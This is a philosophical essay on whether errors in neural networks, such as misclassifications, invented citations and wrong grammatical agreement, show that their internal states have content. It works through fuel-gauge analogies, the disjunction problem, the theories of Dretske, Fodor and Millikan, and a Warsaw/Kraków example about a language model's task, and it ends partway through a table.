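# Error as a test of content in neural networks: misrepresentation, hallucination and malfunction

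## What it means for an internal state to be about something and to get it wrong

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, make several kinds of mistakes. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A language model can support a claim by citing an article that does not exist. A network trained on records of board games can output an illegal move.

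Checking these outputs shows that they are wrong, but it is much less clear whether anything inside the systems was also wrong, in the way a mistaken belief is. The network that produced the illegal move may have contained something like a picture of the board, with a piece on the wrong square. Or it may have contained no such picture, in which case the move was illegal but no internal state was false. Philosophers have long debated the same distinction in animals and people, usually using the term "intentionality", which Franz Brentano reintroduced into philosophy in 1874. It means the directedness of mental states towards things. Many philosophers hold that a state can be about something only if it can misrepresent that thing. If they are right, the errors of neural networks may be evidence about whether networks have meaningful states at all.

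### Content and vehicle

A car's fuel gauge is a convenient example because its purpose is undisputed. The needle at a given angle is the *vehicle*, a physical item with causes and effects. The *content* is what that position indicates about the tank, such as that it is half full. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as the state that has causal powers and produces behaviour. If the needle closes a contact and lights a warning lamp, its position has that effect regardless of what it means. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, adds that the word "vehicle" is useful for discussing an item without deciding which content it carries, or whether it carries any. This neutrality is useful for neural networks, because engineers can read off every number in the system but the content is disputed.

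A state with content can be correct or incorrect. The *truth conditions* of a state or sentence are how things must be for it to be true: "the tank is empty" is true if the tank is empty. A gauge needle that points to half when the tank is 45 per cent full is only slightly wrong, so *accuracy conditions* is a better term for states like this. Whether a state is correct or accurate depends on its content as well as on the world, so the same quarter-full tank can make one needle position right and another wrong. Some contents are instructions, which can go wrong without misrepresenting anything. Martínez's examples are commands that one should not obey and advice that one should not heed. Similarly, a float switch that starts a refill pump at the wrong moment issues a bad command rather than a false report.

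The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of whether a candidate vehicle represents anything at all from the question of why it has one content rather than another. A fuel gauge's needle varies with the fuel in the tank, but also with the height of the float and the current in the wire, so this variation alone doesn't determine what the needle is about. We can say it is about fuel because engineers built the gauge to show fuel and drivers use it that way. But that answer can't explain how minds come to have content in the first place, because the designers' intentions already have content. The gauge example therefore illustrates the vocabulary but leaves open where a network's standard of correctness would come from.

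### Four things that "error" can mean

Suppose a fuel gauge's needle sometimes sticks, and today it points to half when the tank is nearly empty. The needle has the content that the tank is half full, and that content is false, so this is a case of *misrepresentation*.

Suppose someone unplugs the fuel gauge and the needle drops below the lowest mark on the dial. The gauge now gives no reading, so the driver learns nothing about the fuel but isn't misinformed either. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws the same distinction for neural networks. If a pattern of activity carries no information about a property, the network has no representation of that property. Misrepresentation requires a pattern that carries such information across many inputs but, on one input, leads the rest of the system to treat that input as having the property when it does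 not.

A fuel gauge needle that is permanently stuck is a harder case, because two theories of content agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the needle misrepresents the fuel level. On a theory that ties content to information, the needle no longer represents anything, because its position no longer varies with the fuel. A theory that ties content to what an item is supposed to do can count every reading as a misrepresentation, because the needle is still supposed to show the fuel level.

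*Malfunction* is the failure of a part or system to do what it is supposed to do. It can occur together with misrepresentation, as in the sticking needle, but each can also occur alone. A fuel pump that stops pumping malfunctions without misrepresenting anything. On a steep slope, the fuel runs to one end of the tank and lifts the float, so the gauge reads too high although every part works. Harding allows for misrepresentation without malfunction in networks too. A state may be wrong because the part that produces it has malfunctioned, or because the inputs have shifted and left the system in an "uncooperative" environment. Some theorists would not call the second case misrepresentation.

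The distinction also affects how we explain failures. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, replying to a critic, separates failures that misrepresentation explains, such as the difficulties of patients with delusions, from the effects of brain lesions or priming, which he explains by properties of the vehicles, the physical states that carry content. The effects of a cut wire in the dashboard are explained in the same way as those of a lesion.

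Whether an internal state is wrong depends on what determines its content. Suppose a mechanic connects a truck's fuel gauge marked "main" to the reserve tank. The main tank is empty, the reserve is half full, and the gauge reads half. If the label determines what the gauge represents, the reading is wrong, but if the gauge represents whichever tank moves the needle, the reading is correct. Two people could agree on how every wire is connected and still disagree about whether the gauge is wrong.

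The fourth sense is *false output*. Many cars display an estimated range, which a computer calculates from the fuel reading and the average consumption. If the consumption figure is out of date, the range will be wrong even though the fuel reading is right. A fuel reading that is too low and a consumption figure that is too optimistic can also cancel out and give the correct range. A false output is therefore weak evidence of a false state, and a correct output does not rule out a false state.

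### Networks, training and ways of looking inside

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes on the result, called its *activation*. Activations change with the input, while the weights are set in training and stay fixed when the network is in use. During training, an algorithm goes through millions or billions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each example or batch to lower the *loss function*, which measures how far the network's outputs fall short on some task. Nobody assigns a role to a particular activation in the middle layers the way an engineer assigns one to the needle of a gauge.

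Language models learn in two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out in their survey. In *pretraining* the network receives enormous quantities of text, split into words or pieces of words that engineers call tokens, and learns to estimate the probability of each next token given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

The loss at this stage measures how well the model fits the text, whether or not the text is true. *Posttraining* then adapts the model for conversation. Developers train it on examples of prompts and good responses, then on people's rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Any account of what a language model's states are supposed to do has to consider both stages.

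To study an internal state, researchers divide the network at some point. In Harding's notation, the upstream layers turn an input *s* into a list of numbers *h(s)*, and the downstream layers turn *h(s)* into the output. Harding takes the natural vehicle of content to be the whole pattern of these lists across a task's inputs, because a single list is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Similarly, a driver can't interpret one needle angle without the rest of the dial.

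A *probe* is a small classifier trained to decode a property of the input from the network's activations. Researchers train it on the activations *h(s)* for many inputs whose properties they know, such as sentences with a singular or a plural subject, and then test it on new sentences. Success shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic could work out a car's fuel level from the sag of its rear springs, though no part of the car uses the sag to measure fuel.

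In an *intervention*, researchers deliberately change a model's activations and observe the output. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects. This is good evidence that the model relied on that information. It does not yet show that the activations could be correct or incorrect about number, because disrupting a state that helped cause the output without representing anything would have the same effect.

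The four senses of error now have counterparts in a network. Millière and Buckner describe a standard test in which a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" and should prefer "are" to "is". Suppose that it prefers "is". The output is wrong, and at least three internal stories fit it:

- The activations at some layer may carry the value "singular", with the later layers using that value in the normal way. This is the candidate for misrepresentation.
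- The activations may carry no information about number at all, so that the model merely follows the nearest noun.
- The activations may carry the value "plural", as they should, and something further downstream may go wrong.

Any of the three might involve a malfunction, depending on what the parts are supposed to do. The output alone cannot decide between them.

Machine learning uses the word "representation" for almost any internal activation, which Harding calls the thinner use, so the word is a poor guide to whether a state is about something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a canonical 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning as a family of "representation-learning" methods. They accept this engineering sense but object when researchers use it to draw conclusions that require the stronger one. For example, some research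 compares two models by checking whether inputs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. Large models score as increasingly similar on such measures, but Landau and Keren think this similarity doesn't settle what either model's states are about. Two gauge needles that always move together may both be tracking fuel or both be tracking battery voltage.

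### The argument from error

With these distinctions in place, the case for content in neural networks can take the form of a short argument:

1. A state has content only if it can misrepresent.
2. Some errors of neural networks are misrepresentations.
3. So some states of neural networks have content.

The first premise has wide but not universal support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to genuine representation. For example, a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun. Martínez lists room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on theories of representation. A common reason is that simple causal theories leave no such room: if a state means whatever causes it, then a state that seems to mistake one thing for another is instead a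 correct report of "this or that". The premise requires only that error be possible, so a gauge that could misread the tank satisfies it even if it never has.

The first premise states a necessary condition: a state can have content only if it can be in error. This does not mean that an observed failure is enough to show content, since a fuel pump can fail without having any beliefs about petrol.

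The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that some of a network's errors are misrepresentations. Only a state with content can misrepresent, so calling an adversarial misclassification or an invented citation a misrepresentation at the outset assumes the conclusion. Independent support for the premise requires a standard that makes a particular internal state correct or incorrect, and this standard must come from something other than the observer's disappointment with the output. It also requires evidence that the state departed from the standard on the occasion in question. The first premise, that a state has content only if it can misrepresent, is still useful, mostly for ruling content out. If no such standard exists for any of a network's states, then by this premise none of them has content, however well the network performs.

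On the rival description, the failures are real, but truth conditions play no part in them. Training produced a device that usually turns inputs into outputs that people want. An unusual input, or a gap in what the training covered, drives the activations to values from which the later layers compute an unwanted output. This explanation mentions weights, activations and a missed target, but it doesn't need a false state. The resulting label or sentence is wrong by the standards of the people who read it. Some defenders of this kind of description hold a general view about minds; radical enactivists, for example, maintain that basic minds have no content. Egan takes a milder position in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. She treats talk of neural activity representing its distal causes as a gloss on a purely causal theory. Theorists justify the gloss partly by its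 usefulness, which includes letting them assess states for accuracy. Harding finds it compelling that current language models represent linguistic properties, but admits that talk of representation could turn out to be entirely misleading. In that case, explanations of a model would describe either how it manipulates its numbers or which outputs it gives for which inputs, and no claim about what its states represent would be true.

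## Why many theories require that a state can misrepresent

Many theories hold that a state has content only if it can misrepresent, largely because a simpler theory failed. On that theory, a state is about whatever causes it. This works for some natural signs. The rings in a tree stump show the tree's age because each year of growth adds a ring. But such signs cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares Colleen's measles spots with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If the spots mean measles, then Colleen has measles, but someone can utter the sentence when she doesn't have measles. Thoughts can also be false, so a theory of what they are about has to explain how this is possible.

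### How correlation removes error

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of a person who sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The cow causes a state that horses usually cause. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about horses or cows at night, so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any apparent error. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1984 paper by Fodor.

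Some numbers make the problem precise. A detector looks at 200 scenes, of which 95 show horses, 5 show cows at night and 100 show neither. It fires on all the horses and all the cows at night, and on nothing else. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here R is whether the detector fires, and z is whether a candidate content is true of the scene. H(R) is the uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the average uncertainty about R once we know z. The detector fires on exactly half the scenes, so H(R) is 1 bit.

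- If z is "horse or cow at night", knowing z settles whether the detector fires. No uncertainty remains, so the detector carries 1 bit about z.
- If z is "horse", knowing that a scene shows a horse settles the matter, but 105 scenes show no horse and the detector fires on 5 of them. The uncertainty in a split of 5 to 100 is about 0.276 bits. Multiplying by the share of such scenes, 105/200, gives 0.145 bits, so the detector carries about 0.855 bits about z.

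A rule that assigns the best-correlated content therefore assigns "horse or cow at night". With that content the detector is right about all 200 scenes, whereas with the content "horse" it is wrong about five. The same result holds for any detector, because we can describe the set of scenes on which it fires, and no other content can carry more information than that description. A lower threshold of 0.8 bits would admit "horse", but it would also admit "horse or cow at night", and we would need something besides correlation to choose between them.

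Researchers who label the parts of neural networks face the same choice. They often look for *features*, patterns of activation that respond to a recognisable kind of input. To find a horse feature, for example, they search for activations that are high when horses are present and low when they are absent. Suppose that an image network contains a pattern that the later layers use as a sign of a horse, and that dark photographs of cows sometimes activate it. Judging by the recorded activations, the pattern could equally well be a horse feature that is sometimes wrong or a feature for two kinds of scene that is always right, which engineers would call "polysemantic". A search for the best match to horses may even miss the pattern that the network uses for horses, because that pattern sometimes errs.

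Someone who calls the network wrong because the photograph shows a cow is judging it by the labeller's standard. The training objective may set a different standard. For example, a language model that continues a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims is predicting the text well, even though the claims are false.

Not every unexpected activation is an error, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make people think of dogs without making them believe anything false. Similarly, a horse feature in a language model could respond to a riddle whose answer is "horse". A theory of content has to explain why the feature is not about the riddle, even though its response to the riddle is not an error.

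### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske developed the best-known information-based theory of content, but he saw that information alone could not account for error. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if the probability that *s* is F is 1 given *r* and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading guarantees this, assuming that the spring and wiring stay as they are.

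Dretske gives several reasons for demanding a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is F (probability 0.91) and that it is G (0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, since the joint probability could fall below 0.9. Information would also get lost in copying, because two links that each met the threshold could form a chain that fell below it. Under this strict definition, the horse detector carries the information that a horse or a cow at night is present, but not that a horse is present, because only 95 of its 100 firings come with a horse.

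Information in this sense cannot be false. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, and he uses learning to explain how. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Dretske thinks structures in the brain acquire such roles when people learn concepts, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same type of structure occurs without the information it developed to carry. Its content is still "bird", so the child has a false belief.

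Fodor objected that we cannot say when learning stops and use begins. This is less of a problem for an artificial network whose weights stay fixed after training. His other objection applies equally to networks and children. Cash illustrates it in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations* with a learner, Diedre, who trains only on kangaroos and later sees a wallaby, which activates her kangaroo representation. A wallaby shown to her on the last day of training would have activated it too. Causal laws cover what would happen as well as what did happen, so the training connected Diedre's representation to kangaroos or wallabies, and her response to the wallaby is correct.

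The difficulty appears in the horse example if we remove the five cows at night from the training scenes. In the remaining 195 scenes, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" are true in exactly the same cases. They therefore carry the same information, and the training record gives no basis for choosing between them. The teacher's intention to teach "horse" would provide one, but an intention already has content, and the theory was supposed to explain where content comes from.

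All water contains oxygen atoms, so Dretske also has to explain why a child who has learned to recognise water does not have a concept of things containing oxygen. He suggests testing the child on rust and air, which also contain oxygen. The child will not respond to them as water, so the response does not depend on oxygen. But if responses to untrained samples help to determine content, the child's response to the aeroplane seems to count too, and the objection returns.

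Cash quotes the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who defends Dretske by arguing that a correlation can be reliable even though it could fail, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable. That is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't explain why the content is "kangaroo" rather than something broader. Cash prefers to replace the list of causes with a description. If Diedre trained on kangaroos and walruses, her state might mean "a beast which gets around by hopping on its back legs". This content is more natural than "kangaroo or wallaby or frog or grasshopper", but it too makes her response to the wallaby correct, when it was supposed to be an error.

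### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution does not need a special period of learning. He starts from the thought that cows at night cause the horse state only because horses do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory gives a state the content "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, its power to do so depends on the power of horses to do so, and the reverse is not true.
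3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about horses would immediately break the others.

If horses stopped causing the state, cows at night would stop causing it too, because they cause it only by looking like horses. But if the person's night vision improved, cows would stop causing the state and horses would still cause it. This asymmetry makes "horse" the content and the response to the cow an error. The third condition excludes associations that depend on history. For example, a bell may make a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean food.

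One objection is that some causes bypass perception. An electrode can trigger a brain state whether or not horses can, so its power to trigger the state does not depend on theirs, and the second condition fails. This objection applies especially to artificial networks, because a researcher can set almost any activation by hand. Another problem is that a horse affects the state only through patterns on the retina, or pixels in a network. If horses looked different, they could stop triggering the state even though the same patterns still triggered it. If horses affected the state through a single pattern, the theory would therefore imply that the state is about that pattern. When many patterns are involved, there may be no law on which all the others depend.

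The more basic difficulty is to explain why the dependence exists. Fodor uses the dependence to explain what the state means, so he cannot rely on the obvious explanation, which is that the state means "horse" and people mistake cows for horses.

Robert Rupert proposed a rule in 1999 that uses a creature's actual history instead. Under this rule, a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently. Suppose that 45 of the 100 scenes where the horse detector did not fire showed cows by day. Horses triggered it 95 times out of 95 and cows only 5 times out of 50, so the content is "horse" and the five firings at cows are errors. The rule gives the right answer here partly because it limits the candidates to natural kinds in advance, which excludes "cow at night". But it can also give the wrong answer. A child might think of pigs more reliably when asked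 "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when looking at a pig, and the child's term would then refer to the question.

None of these proposals is generally accepted. Other theories base a state's content on its function, meaning what it is supposed to do, rather than on what causes it. On all these views, a theory that counts every mistake as a correct report has assigned the wrong contents.

### Objections to the requirement

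Some philosophers doubt that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that these models use internal representations, and offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman does not require that the state be able to misrepresent.

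Yetman's reason is that representations do not by themselves explain success or failure. A driver who uses a map of Toronto in the usual way will reliably reach the right street, but one who lines up its compass rose backwards and makes only half of the right turns it indicates will reliably get lost. Conversely, a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would.

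These examples count against the claim, which Yetman attributes to Shea, that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. But they do not show that something can represent without being able to misrepresent. Yetman describes the highway map as incorrect about the other streets, which makes sense only if the map can be right or wrong about them.

Leaving out error also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. The horse detector carries information both about horses and about the wider category "horse or cow at night". If it guides an animal's behaviour, that behaviour may be robustly related to both. Yetman's conditions could then give the detector both contents, and when it responded to a cow at night, it would be wrong under the first content and right under the second.

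A different objection is that some states have content but could not be false, such as the belief that seven is prime. Under Dretske's definition, no signal has a necessary truth as its content, because the probability of that truth is already 1 before the signal arrives. Causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, so thoughts about numbers may get their content in another way. Defenders of the requirement can apply it to kinds of state rather than to each instance. For example, someone who can judge that seven is prime can use the same concepts to judge, wrongly, that nine is prime.

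Yetman adds that knowledge represents but cannot misrepresent, since nobody can know something false. A similar reply is that a belief that counts as knowledge might have been false, just as a winning lottery ticket might have lost. We would then not have called the belief knowledge. This reply assumes that knowledge is a belief that meets further conditions, which some philosophers deny.

### Errors that never vary

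The theories of Dretske and Fodor try to allow for occasional mistakes, but a creature might also make the same mistake every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, says that a representation *reliably misrepresents* a property when it attributes the property to objects, most or all of which lack it, and would make the same error again in the same types of circumstances. She compares this to a school test that gives a pupil the same score every time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

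Mendelovici's main example is colour. Some philosophers hold that physical objects have no colours of the kind we experience. If they are right, our experience of a tomato as red is wrong in the same way each time. The error is still useful, because it can help us find a red car in a car park. Such errors are a problem for what Mendelovici calls tracking theories, on which a state represents what it correlates with under certain favoured conditions. Depending on the theory, these may be conditions in which the state helps the creature, or in which similar states helped its ancestors. On these theories, a state cannot be wrong in the conditions that fix its content, but a useful and constant error would occur in exactly those conditions. The theories therefore imply that the experience correctly represents something else, such as the way a surface reflects light.

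In that paper, Mendelovici argues that a theory of content should not rule out such errors, though she does not try to prove that they exist. One of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a person who represents certain objects as intrinsically heavy, a property that nothing has. This person might conclude that an object that is hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. The mistaken content explains the mistaken inference, and a theory that assigned an accurate content instead would lose that explanation. She also objects that a theory of content should not commit anyone to the existence of colours.

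Her argument partly supports the requirement that error be possible, because it implies that theories should allow more error. But it counts against a common way of meeting that requirement, which is to guarantee that a state is correct in favoured conditions and allow mistakes only elsewhere.

In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) defends teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from functions. He argues that these theories can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that the remaining cases are not a serious problem, and that the theories do not depend on any particular view of colour. A function could allow for frequent error. An alarm state might mean "predator" even if predators cause only 5 of every 100 alarms, as long as those 5 explain why the creature has the alarm. Constant error is harder to accommodate, because there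 would be no correct cases to explain why the state is useful. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) replies that Artiga concedes that teleosemantics cannot account for what she calls "clean" cases. She maintains that it should.

The two sides disagree about whether a theory of content may imply that some kinds of systematic error are impossible. Suppose every horse in a network's training photographs stood on grass, and a pattern of activation came to respond only to grass. A tracking theory could imply that the pattern correctly represents grass. Someone who thinks the pattern represents horses, and so misrepresents grass as a horse, would need evidence other than the correlation, such as how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

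### Three levels of representation

The requirement does not fit every scientific use of the word "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels and present them as suited to different kinds of research, rather than as steps towards a correct definition.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, which is the thin sense of representation common in machine learning. Baker and colleagues point out that this level has no principle for identifying misrepresentation. In their example, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, but its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

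At Level 2, the information must also be useful for some goal, or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. They ask readers to assume that objects that look like faces, such as some electrical outlets, produce the same response there as real faces. This is a thought experiment, since the study their pictures come from did find differences. At Level 1, the response would represent "face or face-like object", which is the disjunction problem again. Once we add that the system's task is to identify other humans, we can call the response to an outlet a misrepresentation.

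The format of a representation can also provide a standard for error. Faces and face-like objects might produce different patterns of activity, but a simple decoder that separates patterns with a straight boundary would put some of them on the wrong side. Baker and colleagues say these mistakes may count as misrepresentations.

The weakness of Level 2 is that the researcher chooses the task and the decoder. If the task were to find anything with a face-like arrangement of parts, the response to the outlet would be correct. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which task is right.

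At Level 3, the system must use the state. When a hand grasps at empty air, a researcher can look for the internal state that had the effect an object would normally have, and can change that state to test whether it caused the grasp. This connects the error to a particular state on a particular occasion, but it does not always determine the state's content. For example, offering a carrot is as appropriate for a cow as for a horse, so the action would not show which animal the person's state was about.

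Baker and colleagues also suggest that "misuse" could count as a kind of misrepresentation. In the prism example, the system has usable information about the object's location but turns it into the wrong movement. Yetman's driver with the backwards compass has the same problem, but there it seems better to say the map is accurate and the driver uses it badly. Keeping misuse separate from misrepresentation preserves the difference between a false state and a fault in the processes that use the state.

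### The version of the premise that survives

The premise is false if it means that every state with content could itself be false, because the belief that seven is prime cannot be false. It does not apply at Level 1, where "representation" means only that a state carries information. A more careful version avoids both problems: if a state is about something that could have been otherwise, whatever gives the state its content must allow a state of the same kind to occur with the same content even when that content is false. It does not require errors to explain failures or the state to be right most of the time.

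In this form, the premise is mainly a test for claims about content. A researcher who says that an activation pattern represents horses needs a reason other than its correlation with horses to choose "horse" over "horse or cow at night".

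## Whether training gives a network's states a standard of correctness

The best-developed reason for preferring "horse" to "horse or cow at night" appeals to function. A heart makes a thumping noise whenever it pumps blood, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, because it kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even when the heart is in cardiac arrest. Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to states that carry information. If a detector exists because it responded to horses, it is supposed to respond to horses, and its response to a cow is a mistake.

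A theory based on functions can allow for frequent error because a thing can have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution selected these cells because their activity carried information about edges in the scene, so a cell misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge or stays silent when there is one.

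A heart can stop working without anything being false, and critics of teleosemantics deny that functions can supply truth conditions at all. Even its defenders disagree about which contents functions supply, and therefore about which failures are errors.

### Bacteria, frogs and three theories

In a 1986 paper, Dretske made famous the test case of some bacteria that live in water and die if they get too much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down towards the north, so bacteria that follow them north swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. If someone moves these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, or holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the bacteria's magnets are supposed to indicate where the safe water is and have indicated it wrongly, or that they are supposed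 to indicate the direction of the magnetic field and have done so correctly.

The other standard case is the frog. Cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. In a pond these things are mostly flies, but the frog also snaps at pellets that an experimenter flicks past it.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on the parts of the system that use it, which she calls its *consumers*. The book chapter *Teleosemantics* explains her idea with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each response helps the monkeys survive only in certain circumstances, and those circumstances are the call's truth condition. In the frog, the consumers are the systems that control the tongue and digest the catch. They benefited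 the frog's ancestors only when the catch was food, so the state means something like "food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. The bacterium's swimming keeps it alive only if its internal magnet points towards safe water, so the bacteria near the bar magnet are also in error.

Karen Neander instead considers what the *producing* mechanism responds to. Evolution favoured frogs whose cells fired at small, dark, moving things, so that is the property the cells are supposed to respond to. A pellet has that property, so the frog represents it correctly. On her theory, the frog would still misrepresent a large, motionless stone as small, dark and moving if brain damage made the cells fire at it.

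Shea's theory begins with the tasks a system performs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that an outcome counts as a success on this theory if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces them. Shea recognises three processes that can do this: natural selection, a contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Frogs still snap because snapping caught flies, or nutritious objects, and not merely because it caught dark ones, so catching a pellet is a failure. A state's content is the condition that helps to explain how the system succeeds at its task, which for the frog gives roughly Millikan's answer.

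### Can a mechanism that works properly misrepresent?

The frog in the laboratory is healthy. Its eyes and nerves are working as they always have, and the pellet would have fooled any other frog. Neander discussed this kind of case in *Misrepresenting and malfunctioning* (1995). She pointed out that a part usually has several functions at once, because it does one thing by doing another. By responding to small, dark, moving things, the frog's cells help it catch flies, and catching flies keeps it alive. When the object is a pellet, the cells do the first of these jobs, but the frog doesn't get the benefits that usually follow. Neander thinks we should describe a part by the job that belongs specifically to it.

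This approach matches how scientists study perception, since they find out what a detector responds to by varying the stimulus. But it explains less well why the behaviour is useful, because frogs don't benefit from catching small, dark, moving things as such. It also risks making the content something closer to the senses, such as a pattern on the retina, because the cells respond to a small, dark, moving thing through that pattern.

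On Millikan's and Shea's theories, a mechanism can work properly and still produce a false state, much as a working fuel gauge can read too high on a steep slope. This seems right for many human errors. Someone whose eyesight is excellent can mistake a wax apple for a real one, and we would naturally say that they have a false belief about the apple.

The choice between the theories matters for artificial networks because many of their mistakes occur in these conditions. In the earlier example, a network whose training photographs always showed horses on grass developed an activation pattern that responds to grass. Suppose its later layers use the pattern to output "horse". For Millikan, the pattern means "horse", because the later layers give the right label only when a horse is present. The pattern therefore misrepresents an empty meadow. For Neander, the pattern means "grass", because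 training favoured a pattern that responded to grass, so it is correct about the meadow. The network's output is still wrong, but the mistake comes from treating grass as a sign of horses.

### What gradient descent selects

All three theories need a history that gives parts their functions. In a network, the obvious candidate is training, during which an algorithm called gradient descent changes each weight *w* by a small amount:

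w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here *L* is the loss. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would change if *w* alone changed slightly, and η sets the size of the step. A weight goes down if increasing it would have raised the loss, and up if increasing it would have lowered the loss.

It's not obvious that gradient descent is a form of selection. Natural selection needs a population of organisms that differ from each other and reproduce at different rates, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless maintain, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that the training of language models meets the selection requirement in teleosemantic theories. This is easier to defend on Shea's version of teleosemantics, because learning from feedback can stabilise a disposition without competing variants.

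Another worry is that, because the loss measures only the network's outputs, training may give a function to the whole network but not to its parts. But in evolution, too, whole animals live or die, and we still say that hearts have a function, because pumping explains how the animals survived. Gradient descent connects results to parts more directly than evolution does, since it calculates a separate derivative for every weight.

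The more serious difficulty is that not everything in a trained network helped to reduce the loss. Some patterns are by-products, as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping blood. A probe could find a pattern that correlates with horses even if that pattern never affected an output during training. Such a pattern would have no function that could make it right or wrong. Someone who claims that a pattern has a function must therefore explain how it contributed to the network's success during training, and examining only the finished network is not enough to do this.

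Another problem is that training changes weights, whereas the candidates for content are activations, and a new input can produce activations that never occurred before. Millikan has a good answer to a similar problem about bees. A honeybee's dance can point to a place that no bee has danced about before. It still has content, because a general rule relates the angle of a dance to a direction, and past bees found nectar because dances followed that rule. Similarly, if training favoured certain weights because they produced activations that varied systematically with an object's position, a new activation could indicate a new position.

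The disjunction problem remains despite this. As with Dretske's learning period, if the training photographs include no cows at night, they cannot settle whether a state means "horse" or "horse or cow at night", because every derivative would be the same on either reading. A defender of functions can reply that people labelled the photographs because they showed horses, but this makes people's judgements part of the history that is supposed to fix the content.

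### Warsaw and Kraków

It is especially hard to say what training selected for in language models, because developers train them in stages with different objectives. To show why this matters, Williams builds on an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked language models for the capitals of countries. At certain layers, the model added a list of numbers to its activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The experimenters then inserted the same list while the model processed other prompts. This often changed the output from a country to its capital, such as from "China" to "Beijing", or at least moved the capital up the ranking of possible outputs, but in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

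Suppose Poland now moves its capital to Kraków. Hardly anyone hears about it, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. When asked for the capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". Whether this answer is a mistake depends on the model's task.

| Candidate task | What would make it the task | "Warsaw" after the move | "Kraków" after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
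| Give the most likely next token | Pretraining on text | Success | Failure |
| State the actual capital | Tuning, if it favours true answers | Failure | Success |
| Give the answer that raters believe | Tuning, if it favours agreement with raters | Success until the raters hear of the move | Failure until then |
| Answer users' factual questions | The purpose for which a company deploys the model | Failure | Success |
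| Write lines for a character who has not heard the news | A different purpose for the same model | Success | Failure |

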